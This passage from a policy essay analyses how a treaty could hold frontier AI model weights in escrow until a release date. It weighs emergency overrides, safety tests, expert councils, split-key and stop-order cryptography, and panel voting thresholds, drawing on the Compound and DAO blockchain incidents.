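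However, the result at 5% is weaker than it looks. An override that its holder always uses is worth zero, the same as never setting up an escrow, so the calculation supports promising nothing at least as much as it supports the override. Zero is probably also too high, because recipients who had held back for three years and received nothing might leave the treaty and start racing. If every blocked release were therefore valued at −5 instead of zero, the override at p = 5% would be worth having only if the chance of misuse was below about 59%.

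Limiting the override to temporary holds has the opposite effect, and can justify keeping it even when the holder is trusted much less. Suppose a holder acting in bad faith could delay the release for only a year, the delay reduced the benefit by a fifth, and an honest test then decided whether the release went ahead. At p = 1%, the override would be worth having if the chance of misuse was below about 34%, instead of 7%.

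The calculation also adds together gains and losses that go to different people. Suppose the recipients get all the benefit of a safe model but suffer only a quarter of the harm from a dangerous one, because an engineered disease or a computer worm would spread far beyond their borders. For them, automatic release at p = 5% is worth 7, and they should reject an override if they expect it to be misused more than about 13% of the time. The rest of the world, which gets only the harm, would want the override however often it was misused.

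Finally, the result depends on the 80% detection rate. At p = 2% and a detection rate of 20%, even an override that nobody misused would be slightly worse than having no override (5.62 against 5.80).

### Compound: nine days to stop a payment

Software engineers have already run valuable assets on code that nobody could stop. Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers). Holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to the programs. According to OpenZeppelin, a security firm, each change takes seven days: two before voting opens, three of voting, and two in a queue so that investors who dislike the change can withdraw their money. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the delay also keeps anyone from rushing malicious code through.

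On 29 September 2021, an upgrade to Compound took effect after token holders approved it by 729,781 votes to none. A bug in the upgrade let some users claim far more COMP tokens than they had earned. Within hours they had claimed about 168,000, worth some $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that first built Compound, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the payments. He put the worst case at 280,000 tokens, or about $80 million. Four days later he reported that another 202,472 tokens were at risk, which brought the total to about $160 million, according to Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform’s Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million*.

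Within hours of the discovery, a community member proposed switching off all COMP rewards. Token holders voted in favour, but the proposer cancelled the change on 6 October because it would have broken other services that relied on the rewards. A proper repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty upgrade, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 tokens and left 130,000 unclaimed, while about 200,000 were still outstanding.

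Compound's seven-day rule existed to protect users from bad changes, but it also delayed the repair once a bad change was in force. Compound's losses would have been much worse if so many users had not returned the tokens. Returning a dangerous model's weights would not undo their release in the same way, because a state could keep a copy.

Compound's emergency override is the Pause Guardian, which OpenZeppelin describes as a group of six trusted signers who can immediately suspend certain market functions but need a full vote to restart them. Such an override works only on the functions its designers thought to include, so it can be incomplete, just as a contract can.

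Using an emergency override can also reveal information. In February 2022 OpenZeppelin was handling a different flaw, this one in a Compound market that held about $88 million. It kept the Pause Guardian in reserve because a sudden halt would have alerted attackers to the flaw, which might have affected as many as 30 other services. The developer of the token involved quietly repaired it, and nobody lost any money. A panel that stopped an AI release would face a similar problem. Publishing its reasons might show thieves and rival developers what the model could do, but keeping them secret would make the recipients suspect a pretext.

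### The DAO: a final result that users reversed

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016 (Fortune, 2016) and controlled about 15% of all ether, Ethereum's currency. Several programmers found a flaw in the code, and on 14 June somebody proposed a fix, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. Three days later, before the developers had applied the fix, an attacker used the flaw to take ether from the fund. The program paid out money before it updated the user's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same ether repeatedly. Fortune (2026) puts the loss at roughly $60 million, when all of Ethereum was worth about $1.5 billion. In an open letter, somebody who claimed to be the attacker said they had "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether, since the code allowed it.

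The fund's rules happened to give its users some time. The attacker had moved the ether into an offshoot of The DAO, and Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw it for about 27 days. Friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund, originally worth around $100 million, out of the attacker's reach. Developers prepared a change to Ethereum's software that would freeze the stolen ether from 30 June. On 28 June, security researchers reported on their blog, Hacking Distributed (2016), that the change would let attackers clog the network, and the developers dropped it.

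They then turned to a hard fork, a change to the ledger that is incompatible with the old rules. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, said that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. The developers held an online vote on their software's default setting, and Wilcke regretted that they had to move so fast. On 20 July, 33 days after the attack, the fork moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a program from which investors could reclaim their money. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers add entries to the ledger, were working on the new version. A minority carried on with the old ledger, where the theft was never reversed. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) explained that the foundation was putting its resources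 behind the new ledger but did not oppose people who ran others.

Both systems failed in ways their rules had not provided for, even though token holders had unanimously approved one program and programmers already knew about the flaw in the other. An escrow's lock would also be a program, and it would have to work the first time anyone used it.

The DAO case also casts doubt on whether any release is irrevocable. Most of Ethereum's users had treated its ledger as final until enough money was at stake. The operators of a timelock network might likewise refuse to sign if they believed the release would cause a catastrophe. Some power to stop it will therefore probably exist whatever the treaty says, and the drafters can choose only whether to write rules for that power. Ethereum's users had to improvise, and they needed 33 days and two attempts. If somebody found a grave danger in the escrowed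 model in December 2029, the treaty members would have at most a month.

Improvisation has some merit, though. No company could have forced the Ethereum fork through alone, and users had good reason not to fork lightly, because it took effort and damaged Ethereum's reputation. A panel with a written power to stop a release needs only enough signatures, so it might use that power much more readily.

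Ethereum's users could reverse the theft after it had happened because the stolen ether existed only as entries in a ledger that they jointly controlled. The treaty members would not have that option after a release, because nobody can rewrite a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer. On the day of the attack, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into a contract unless the community could easily rewrite the outcome. Frontier weights don't meet that condition, and far more is at stake.

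### Who would hold it

None of this will reassure a recipient that expects the incumbent to hold the override, because the recipient will see a promise that the incumbent can suspend by citing safety as worthless. If a safety excuse leaves the incumbent better off defaulting than delivering, as in the earlier example of time inconsistency, the chance of misuse is close to 100% and the escrow is worth almost nothing.

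An example from Hart suggests how recipients would react. A power company builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later it needs low-ash coal, which the contract did not specify. The mine's owner can demand a high price, because bringing coal from another mine would be very expensive. A company that foresees this may build its plant midway between several mines, even though transport will cost more. Similarly, a treaty member that expected the incumbent to demand concessions in 2029 might keep its own AI programme running throughout. The incumbent would then get less of the restraint it wanted from the treaty.

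The recipients are right about an override held by the incumbent, but the parties can give it to somebody else. Giving it to the recipients would be like the power company buying the mine to protect itself. The recipients would have little reason to delay a safe model, but they might allow the release of a dangerous one if most of the harm would fall on other countries. Hart's theory also allows for joint ownership, which here would mean an override that the incumbent and the recipients could use only together.

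Control can also depend on events. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts, which often give investors control of a young company only if its earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level. Until then, the founder stays in charge. A treaty could likewise withhold the power to stop the release until an agreed warning sign appeared. Accountants can check a company's earnings, but there is no equally settled way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

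## Making a safety test part of the release condition

If an agreed measurement could decide who controls an override, it could also decide the release itself, and then nobody would need an override. In the example, the weights would be released on 1 January 2030 if the model had passed a stated safety test, and would otherwise stay locked. The parties would write the test in 2027, when the incumbent still wants the other members' cooperation and so has a reason to accept fair terms. By 2029 everyone would know what the model had to pass, so an incumbent that wanted more time could not get it just by raising a new concern. A dangerous model would fail the test and stay locked, which avoids the main fault of a release that nobody can stop.

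All this depends on whether people can write a good test three years ahead, and on who reports the result.

### How treaties end

Negotiators have few precedents to follow. Finke surveyed nine treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none had criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly set out how a member can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. START, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear forces, was to run for 15 years, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal.

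Finke's own subject is a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and the question is what should allow the cap to rise. Finke judges the possible conditions by four standards, in this order of importance:

- Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether people have really dealt with the danger, even when somebody is trying to manipulate it.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
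- Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent means that earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

The order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that were less worried would care more about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades are Finke's own judgements:

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
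|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the cap has no planned end) | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later agreement sets the condition | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

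No release condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high on accuracy, and it is harder to verify than a date. Finke expects accuracy and verifiability to conflict in general, because nobody can measure such progress unambiguously.

Finke therefore recommends choosing the conditions later. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, social upheaval and AI systems that escape human control. If the members had not agreed on conditions when the five years ended, they could extend the cap by two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, chiefly if a country outside the treaty was catching up. The fastest construction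 of a frontier data centre has taken about four months. The plan follows the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They set binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

Finke's four standards apply equally well to an escrow, but the recommendation does not. Under a cap, the leading states hold back too, so they have a reason to agree on how the cap should end. An incumbent in an escrow has no such reason, and could reject every draft if the treaty put off writing the test until 2029. The parties would have to write the test in 2027, or at least decide then who could write it later without the incumbent's consent.

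The withdrawal clause would be worse. A depositor that gave four months' notice on 31 August 2029 would be free of the treaty on 31 December, the day before the release. Recipients could safely have such a clause, since they would use it to restart their own AI programmes, but a depositor that leaves must not be able to take the deposit with it.

Accuracy also matters more for an escrow than for a cap. Finke expects the cap to rise in steps, so the members could stop if something went wrong, but the weights are released only once and cannot be recalled.

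### A date alone

A date is the easiest release condition to apply because anyone can check it, nobody can dispute it, and it always arrives. But it includes no safety test, so it protects people only if the danger shrinks with time.

The danger of releasing an escrowed model may well shrink over time. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate that freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. If that lag persisted, a model placed in escrow in January 2027 would have freely downloadable equivalents by November 2028, and releasing it in 2030 would add little danger or benefit. But a treaty that slowed AI development would probably lengthen the lag, so the recipients would get something more valuable and more dangerous.

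The incumbent can't change the release date by itself, but it can prepare for it. Finke warns that interested parties can organise around a known expiry date and lobby for or against renewal. In an escrow, the incumbent would spend 2029 pressing the members to amend the treaty.

### A ceiling on what the model can do

Under a capability ceiling, the weights would be released only if testers found that the model could not do certain dangerous things. AI companies have used a similar rule, called an if-then commitment, since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model has a given dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, its developer must delay the model until certain protections are in place.

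Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education but no special expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model crosses the tripwire if it gives that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. Because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, he sees a case for never publishing such a model's weights, although he would weigh this against the large benefits of open models.

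The treaty could adopt nearly the same rule. The laboratory could test the model before depositing it, but somebody would have to test it again in late 2029, because people may find better ways to prompt it, retrain it or connect it to other tools even if its weights stay the same. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He suggests leaving a buffer, so that the rule takes effect when tests show a model is getting close to such a capability. A wider buffer would block more dangerous models but also more safe ones.

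Only someone with access to the model can test it, and that person can influence the result. Getting the best performance out of a model takes skill and time, so a tester who wants it to pass can stop early, and one who wants it to fail can keep adding tools until it crosses the danger threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how Anthropic's if-then policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have obliged it to add very costly protections or even pause. In an escrow, the incumbent would instead have a reason to find danger.

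Anthropic's experience also suggests that disputes would be common. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic responded cautiously and applied the stricter safeguards. In an escrow, a cautious response would be to keep the model locked, which would deprive the recipients of it.

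In the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. It argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Between April and July 2026, it revised its threshold for automated AI research twice and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once. A company can correct its definitions as it learns, but treaty members who built a definition into a lock in January 2027 would have to keep it for three years.

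The comparison makes an escrow look slightly worse than it is. Anthropic was writing rules for models that did not exist yet, whereas the treaty would cover one model that testers could examine on the day of the deposit. The treaty could also bind the competitors whose behaviour worried Anthropic.

Eleven other companies have adopted policies with if-then commitments like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund point out that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to go further by requiring tests by public agencies or organisations they license, and by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would take the decision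 away from the company that profits from it, but an official or a licensed tester would still have to judge whether a model had reached a threshold.

A ceiling may also rule out every model worth having. *Beyond the Binary* considers the possibility that some models will become too capable for any safe form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them. If the escrowed model were one of these, the treaty members would have held back for three years in return for a model that was bound to fail the safety test.

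### Evidence that defenders are ready

The treaty could instead test how well prepared the world is for the model. Outside defences might protect people even though safeguards inside the model would do little. Karnofsky notes that sufficiently tight controls on materials and on DNA synthesis could make some weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice. The condition might be that by 1 October 2029, 90% of the companies that make DNA to order in member states screen their customers, and that power grid operators have repaired the flaws that the laboratory used the model to find.

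This would give everyone useful work to do during the three years. Inspectors could count the companies and check the repairs, and recount if they disagreed. But the drafters would have had to guess in 2027 whether 90% was enough to make the release safe.

The incumbent's government could keep the lock shut by doing nothing, for example by leaving its own power grid unrepaired. Finke identifies the same weakness in a condition that requires a global AI project, since a state whose participation is required can keep the restrictions in force by staying out. The treaty could avoid this by counting only the work that recipients can finish themselves. An incumbent that neglected its own defences would then mainly endanger itself, though a disease that spread from its territory would also harm its neighbours.

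Counting incidents would be simpler but less reliable. If the treaty required a year without serious harm from AI, somebody who wanted to prevent the release could cause an incident on purpose, as Finke warns. Members would also have to agree on which incidents count. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Even a year without serious harm would be weak evidence that the release is safe, because it would show only that AI was safe under the restrictions.

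### A certificate from experts

Finke also considers a council of experts whose approval would allow the cap to rise. The members could ask the council one broad question, such as whether lifting the restrictions would substantially raise the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years. Or they could ask narrower ones, such as whether researchers had solved a set list of safety problems.

In an escrow, the broad question would be the best safety test of those discussed here, because it would let the council use everything people had learned by 2029, including about dangers that nobody had thought of in 2027. But it would hardly be a rule any more, since a council that can refuse its certificate because of any danger it thinks serious has, in effect, a veto. Finke expects some governments to resent this, since the council might be more cautious than they are or worry about different things.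 Narrow questions would limit the council's freedom, but they would again leave out dangers that nobody had listed.

Narrow questions also give power to whoever writes them. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a system with safeguards. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. The system would have passed a treaty test based on the private trial and failed one based on the public challenge.

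The depositor could build this condition into a lock by splitting the key to the weights. One part would become available on the release date, and the other only when the council signs a certificate. The lock would still check only the signature, so everyone without access to the model would have to trust the council.

The incumbent could delay the release without corrupting the council, simply by handing over the model late. Suppose the tests take six months, so the council has to begin by 1 July 2029. The laboratory spends the spring arguing about security clearances and hands over the model on 1 October. The council then can't finish before April 2030, even though the laboratory hasn't claimed that the model is dangerous and may not have broken any rule.

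Money can also influence the result. Anthropic says the outside reviewers of its risk reports should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue. But it selects the reviewers itself, with the approval of a trust that helps oversee it, and requires an outside review only in limited circumstances. Williams and Freund conclude that, for now, Anthropic is in effect evaluating its own work.

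Under a treaty, the parties could reduce the incumbent's influence by paying for the tests in full on the day of the deposit, leaving a copy of the model where the council can access it, and setting a timetable. The council would still make the decision, and the parties would have to choose the council, which is a hard problem in itself.

### If no result arrives

The treaty must also specify whether the weights are released or stay locked if the council never reports, perhaps because its members are deadlocked or the laboratory has delayed them.

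Suppose that in 300 out of 1,000 such escrows the council produces no result by the release date, and that 2% of those 300 models are dangerous. Releasing them by default would release 6 dangerous models, while keeping them locked by default would withhold 294 safe ones. If a safe release is again worth 10 and a dangerous one does harm of 200, releasing all 300 is worth 1,740, compared with zero for keeping them locked. But councils are probably more likely to deadlock over models that look dangerous. If 5% of the 300 were dangerous, releasing them would be worth −150. The two defaults are equally good when just under 4.8% of the models are dangerous.

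The choice of default would also affect how often results go missing. If the lock stays shut until a result arrives, the incumbent gains from every delay, and 300 missing results might become 600. If the lock opens when no result arrives, an incumbent that fears the model has a strong reason to hand it over for testing promptly. Recipients might then try to stall instead, for example by refusing to appoint their share of the council, but they have fewer ways to do so because the laboratory controls the model. A default of release therefore gives the party best able to get the test done a reason to do it, but it risks releasing a dangerous model that nobody has finished testing.

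A compromise would be to open the lock only if the incumbent caused the delay, but somebody would then have to rule on who caused it.

The two defaults also need different locks. A default of staying locked is easy to build, because part of the key becomes available only when the council issues its certificate. A default of release is harder, because a timelock can't respond to a finding of danger. Custodians would have to keep part of the key and hand it over on 1 January 2030 unless the council had reported a danger, and they might refuse even if the council had reported none.

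### Releasing the model in stages

If release depends on a single pass-or-fail test, every dispute is about whether to release the whole model. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, in which a model becomes more widely available as evidence of its safety accumulates. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on risk thresholds and test methods. Most models might still be open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded the risk thresholds but had clear scientific value, developers would let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without access to the weights.

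In the example, every treaty member might get sandbox access on 1 January 2030 without a test. Approved laboratories in member states could receive the weights after the council had certified the laboratories' security, and governments could receive them after a further test of the model. A disputed result would then delay one stage, and treaty members would still have sandbox access in the meantime. The council would also learn from each stage before deciding on the next.

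But every stage that needs a certificate can add delay. If each of the two certificates had an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, governments would get the weights on schedule only 64% of the time. The weights could also be stolen from a vetted laboratory before the council had finished the final test, and they would then be beyond recall. And the incumbent might be content to leave the recipients in the sandbox indefinitely, so the treaty would need a deadline and a default for each stage.

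## How a veto over release can be built, and the voting arithmetic

A safety test written in 2027 can miss a danger that nobody foresaw. The treaty could instead leave the judgement to the panel of 15 and limit its power by fixing how many members must agree, how early they must act and how long they can delay the release. Someone can favour this bounded override while admitting that the panel might misuse it, in the hope that the limits will make misuse hard to organise and cap the harm.

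If the panel does nothing, a split-key design blocks the release, while a stop-order design lets it go ahead.

### Splitting the key

The depositor splits the key to the weights into two strings. If the key is 1011, the depositor picks a random string, say 0110, and compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result is 1101. Neither 0110 nor 1101 reveals anything about the key on its own, but comparing them in the same way gives back 1011. The depositor time-locks one string to 1 January 2030 and gives the other to the panel.

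The panel's string must itself be divided into 15 shares. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. If any two shares should be enough to recover the secret, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. For example, if the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the first three key holders get the heights 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone is compatible with any secret. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine.

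The panel cannot release the weights early, because half of the key is still time-locked. drand's *Timelock Encryption* acknowledges that malicious operators could open the time lock early, but they would also get only half of the key.

The weakness is that a refusal needs no justification and may not even be deliberate. When a key holder doesn't provide a share, the recipients can't tell whether the holder believes the model is dangerous, is obeying a government that wants more time, or has lost the share.

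In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its own election because one of three trustees had lost his key. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the system required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes. The association required only two keys for the repeat election, which gave up some of that protection. If each trustee has an independent 5% chance of losing a key, a rule that needs all three keys fails 14% of the time, and one that needs two fails 0.7% of the time. A panel of 15 that had to be unanimous would fail 54% of the time.

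A key holder can also sabotage the release by submitting a false share, which would give the recipients the wrong key. *Send Message to the Future?* (2024) proposes shares that anyone can check when their holders reveal them, and blockchain payments that reward honest holders. Checking doesn't help when a holder submits no share. The treaty could fine members who fail to respond, but it would have to let them record a refusal. Otherwise, it would also fine members who honestly thought the model was dangerous.

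### Releasing the key unless the panel objects

*ETHTID* (2021) describes Kill Cord, a 2018 Ethereum project that works as a dead man's switch. Its user schedules the release of a secret and can postpone it by "checking in". If the user stops checking in, the secret is released.

An escrow could use a more general method that Gailly and colleagues outline in their paper on tlock. A network that signs round numbers can also sign a string describing a condition. Their example requires the round number, which stands for a date, to exceed 100 and a pool to hold more than 999 tokens. The network signs that exact string only when both parts are true, and its signature is the key to everything encrypted under the string. Randamu's *blocklock-solidity*, a 2025 software library, offers developers a similar service for conditions that blockchain programs can check.

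In the invented escrow, the method might work as follows:

1. The depositor encrypts the key to the weights under the string "it is 1 January 2030 or later, and escrow 17 has no valid stop order".
2. A stop order becomes valid if ten panel members sign it and a public record accepts it before a deadline.
3. After the deadline, each node in the network checks the clock and the record. If there is no valid order, it signs the string on the release date, and the nodes' signatures combine into the decryption key as they do in tlock.

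A lost share or an absent member no longer blocks the release, and an incumbent that wants to delay it needs ten people willing to sign. But the network's operators have more discretion than under an ordinary time lock. They would know which escrow they were signing for, and they could refuse without disrupting anyone else's locked data. Enough operators acting together could block the release without an objection from the panel, or release the weights despite a valid order to delay.

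Removing the operators altogether would require witness encryption, which lets anyone decrypt the data if they can supply evidence that a condition is true. Gailly and colleagues, writing in 2023, mention a 2018 design that used Bitcoin as its clock, but it relied on a mathematical tool that nobody had yet built securely.

### Proving that nobody objected

Anyone can prove that a stop order exists by showing its ten signatures, but there is no such proof that an order doesn't exist, because ten members might have signed one that the nodes have never seen.

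Digital money has the same problem. A chain of signatures can show that somebody received a coin, but not that they haven't already spent it elsewhere. As Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, satoshi, explained in *Re: Not a suggestion*, checking for the absence of an earlier payment "requires global knowledge of all transactions". The treaty would therefore have to say that a stop order counts only if it appears on an agreed public record by the deadline. The nodes could then confirm that there was no valid stop order by checking that one complete record.

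Web browsers already rely on records of this kind. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes certificate transparency, a system in which browsers accept a website's identity certificate only with proof that it appears in a public log. The log's software turns each entry into a short fingerprint, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. Altering or deleting any entry changes this final fingerprint. In a log of a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that a given entry is there. If the log is sorted, its keeper can also prove that an entry is missing by showing the two adjacent entries it would fall between.

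Anyone can check these proofs without trusting the log's keeper. But the keeper might accept a stop order and then leave it out, or show the panel one version of the log and the network another. To detect conflicting versions, the panel, the nodes and the treaty members would have to compare final fingerprints before anyone signed. To prove an omission, the panel would also need a receipt for its order. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) shows how the holder of a valid receipt can prove that an entry is missing from the log without revealing the entry. The proof takes about five seconds to produce and three to check. A panel could use something similar to show that the keeper had left out its order while keeping the details of the danger secret.

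Such a proof is useless once the weights are out, so the treaty needs a gap between the deadline and the release. If the record closed at the start of 29 December 2029, the parties would have three days to settle disputes about what was on it, but the panel could not act on a danger discovered during that time. A reckless recipient might also try to stop the panel from recording an order by attacking the log's computers just before the deadline. To guard against this, the parties could run several logs and accept an order recorded in any one of them.

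### How many votes should stop a release?

If k of n members must sign for a release, any n − k + 1 of them can block it, since that leaves only k − 1 to sign. On a panel of 15 where ten must sign, six can block. For blocking to require ten refusals, the treaty has to let any six members release the weights.

Suppose each of the 15 members judges the model independently, recognises a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time. The chance that at least ten members recognise a real danger is about 94%, and the chance that at least ten raise a false alarm about a safe model is about two in ten million. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds, and for panels on which five members have decided in advance and the other ten still judge honestly.

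| Votes that stop a release | Dangerous releases stopped | The same, if five members never vote to stop | Safe releases stopped | The same, if five members always vote to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 79% | 100% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1.3% | 100% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 68% | 0.003% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 11% | under 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 65% | 0% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

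If any single member can stop a release, the panel blocks 79% of safe models even when every member is honest. If a stop requires ten votes, false alarms almost disappear, but the panel becomes easy to disable. If five of the fifteen members never vote to stop, the other ten must all recognise the danger to block a release.

A threshold of eight looks better than ten on these figures, unless the parties mainly fear members who want delay. An incumbent that wants to force a stop has to control as many members as the threshold requires, while a recipient that wants to prevent any stop has to control 16 minus that number. Each vote added to the threshold therefore makes it harder to force a stop and easier to prevent one. At a threshold of eight, the incumbent and the recipient each need to control eight members.

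A panel is much better than a single tester if its members are independent. In the earlier calculation, with 1% of models dangerous, a single tester with the same error rates was worth having only if the chance of misuse was below about 7%. With a panel of 15 and a threshold of ten votes, that limit rises to about 19%.

Absent members make a dangerous release harder to stop under one design and easier under the other. Suppose three members have died or lost their keys by December 2029. If ten must sign a stop order, ten of the remaining 12 have to recognise the danger, and the panel stops only 56% of dangerous releases. If the treaty instead uses a split key that any six members can use to release the capabilities, the three missing members count as refusals. Seven more members then need to refuse, and the panel stops 98% of dangerous releases.

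### Voting without being the only one

An honest member may also hesitate to vote against release, because if only two or three people object, their governments and the recipients will know whom to blame. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, studies this problem among people with controversial views, such as professors who would sign an open letter only if 200 colleagues signed too. In his proposed contract, an administrator keeps the signatures secret unless the threshold is reached, then publishes all the names together.

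The contract helps when the protection it gives outweighs the burden of signing. The effect is modest in Cashman's numerical example, where people join once an index of how favourable conditions are reaches 0.618, compared with 0.643 if they have to speak openly from the start. The contract also depends on its administrator not leaking the signers' names.

A panel could collect stop votes this way and post the order only when it had ten. But if nine members voted to stop and nobody else found out, the recipients would receive the model without knowing that most of the panel considered it dangerous. Cashman distinguishes hiding only the names after a failed attempt from hiding the count as well. Publishing a count of nine without the names would warn the recipients and still give the nine members some protection.

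### Members who think alike

The 94% figure holds only if members judge independently, which is unrealistic. All 15 would probably read the same test reports and rely on the same laboratory for access to the model, so they would all miss a flaw that those tests cannot reveal. In the extreme case where members always agree, the panel stops 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones at any threshold, the same as one person would.

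Governments may also tell their members how to vote. Aarne and Petrie raise this problem in discussing who should approve new rules for AI chips. A state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but it would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. Suppose five states each appoint three members of the escrow panel, and each state's members vote together. The ten votes needed to stop a release then require four states. If each state recognises a danger 80% of the time, the panel stops 74% of dangerous releases, compared with 94% if all 15 members voted independently with the same accuracy. If each state mistakes a safe release for a dangerous one 10% of the time, the chance of stopping a safe release rises from two in ten million to about one in 2,000.

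Drawing members from different professions and giving them separate test teams would help more than adding seats, because extra members who always vote with the others add nothing to the panel's judgement.

### Why large states would want their own veto

In Aarne and Petrie's preferred arrangement for chips, a few states or blocs, rather than a large panel, would approve changes to the rules. All of them would have to sign each change, so any one could veto it. Smaller states might share one approver's seat. Requiring every signature makes it hard for one government to use the rules for its own political ends, but agreement takes longer as the group grows. The approver least worried about a risk also decides whether everyone else gets protection from it.

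When release from an escrow requires unanimity, the most cautious or most self-interested member decides. Requiring unanimity to stop a release instead leaves the decision to the member least worried about the danger.

The alternative is a supermajority, in which k of n votes are enough and some states may have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this unless each has enough votes to block a rule alone. Otherwise, other states could combine against a major state, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it mainly uses, or by forcing a leading AI state to share its technology. They put the blocking share at n − k votes, but it is n − k + 1. If ten of 15 votes are needed, five refusals still leave ten, so blocking takes six. They also see an argument for supermajorities, because a check on any single state could prevent power from becoming too concentrated.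 States might accept that check if they didn't know which of them it would restrain.

An escrow is meant to make a leading AI state share its technology, so the incumbent's government would probably insist on enough votes to block release. If release needed ten of 15 votes, six votes would block it, and the recipients would still depend on the incumbent. They could instead ask for a rule that stopping a release takes ten votes, and give the incumbent no more than six. With six votes, the incumbent could defeat a stop but couldn't impose one on its own.

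Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting vetoes, so that AI development would go ahead only with the consent of all the major stakeholders. This could be seen as justified because the consequences might be existential for humanity. They think it would be most feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research, so that a deadlock wouldn't shut down AI systems already in use.

That argument is weaker for an escrow. A state that vetoed all AI research on the controlled chips would stop its own research too, unless it had found a way round the controls. An incumbent that vetoed the release of escrowed weights could keep using its own copy, so it would lose little by vetoing and could demand concessions for lifting the veto. Aarne and Petrie worry about similar demands over chip rules that expire, and suggest letting some fraction of the approvers keep the existing rules in force. The equivalent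 protection for an escrow is a veto that expires.

### A hold that has to end

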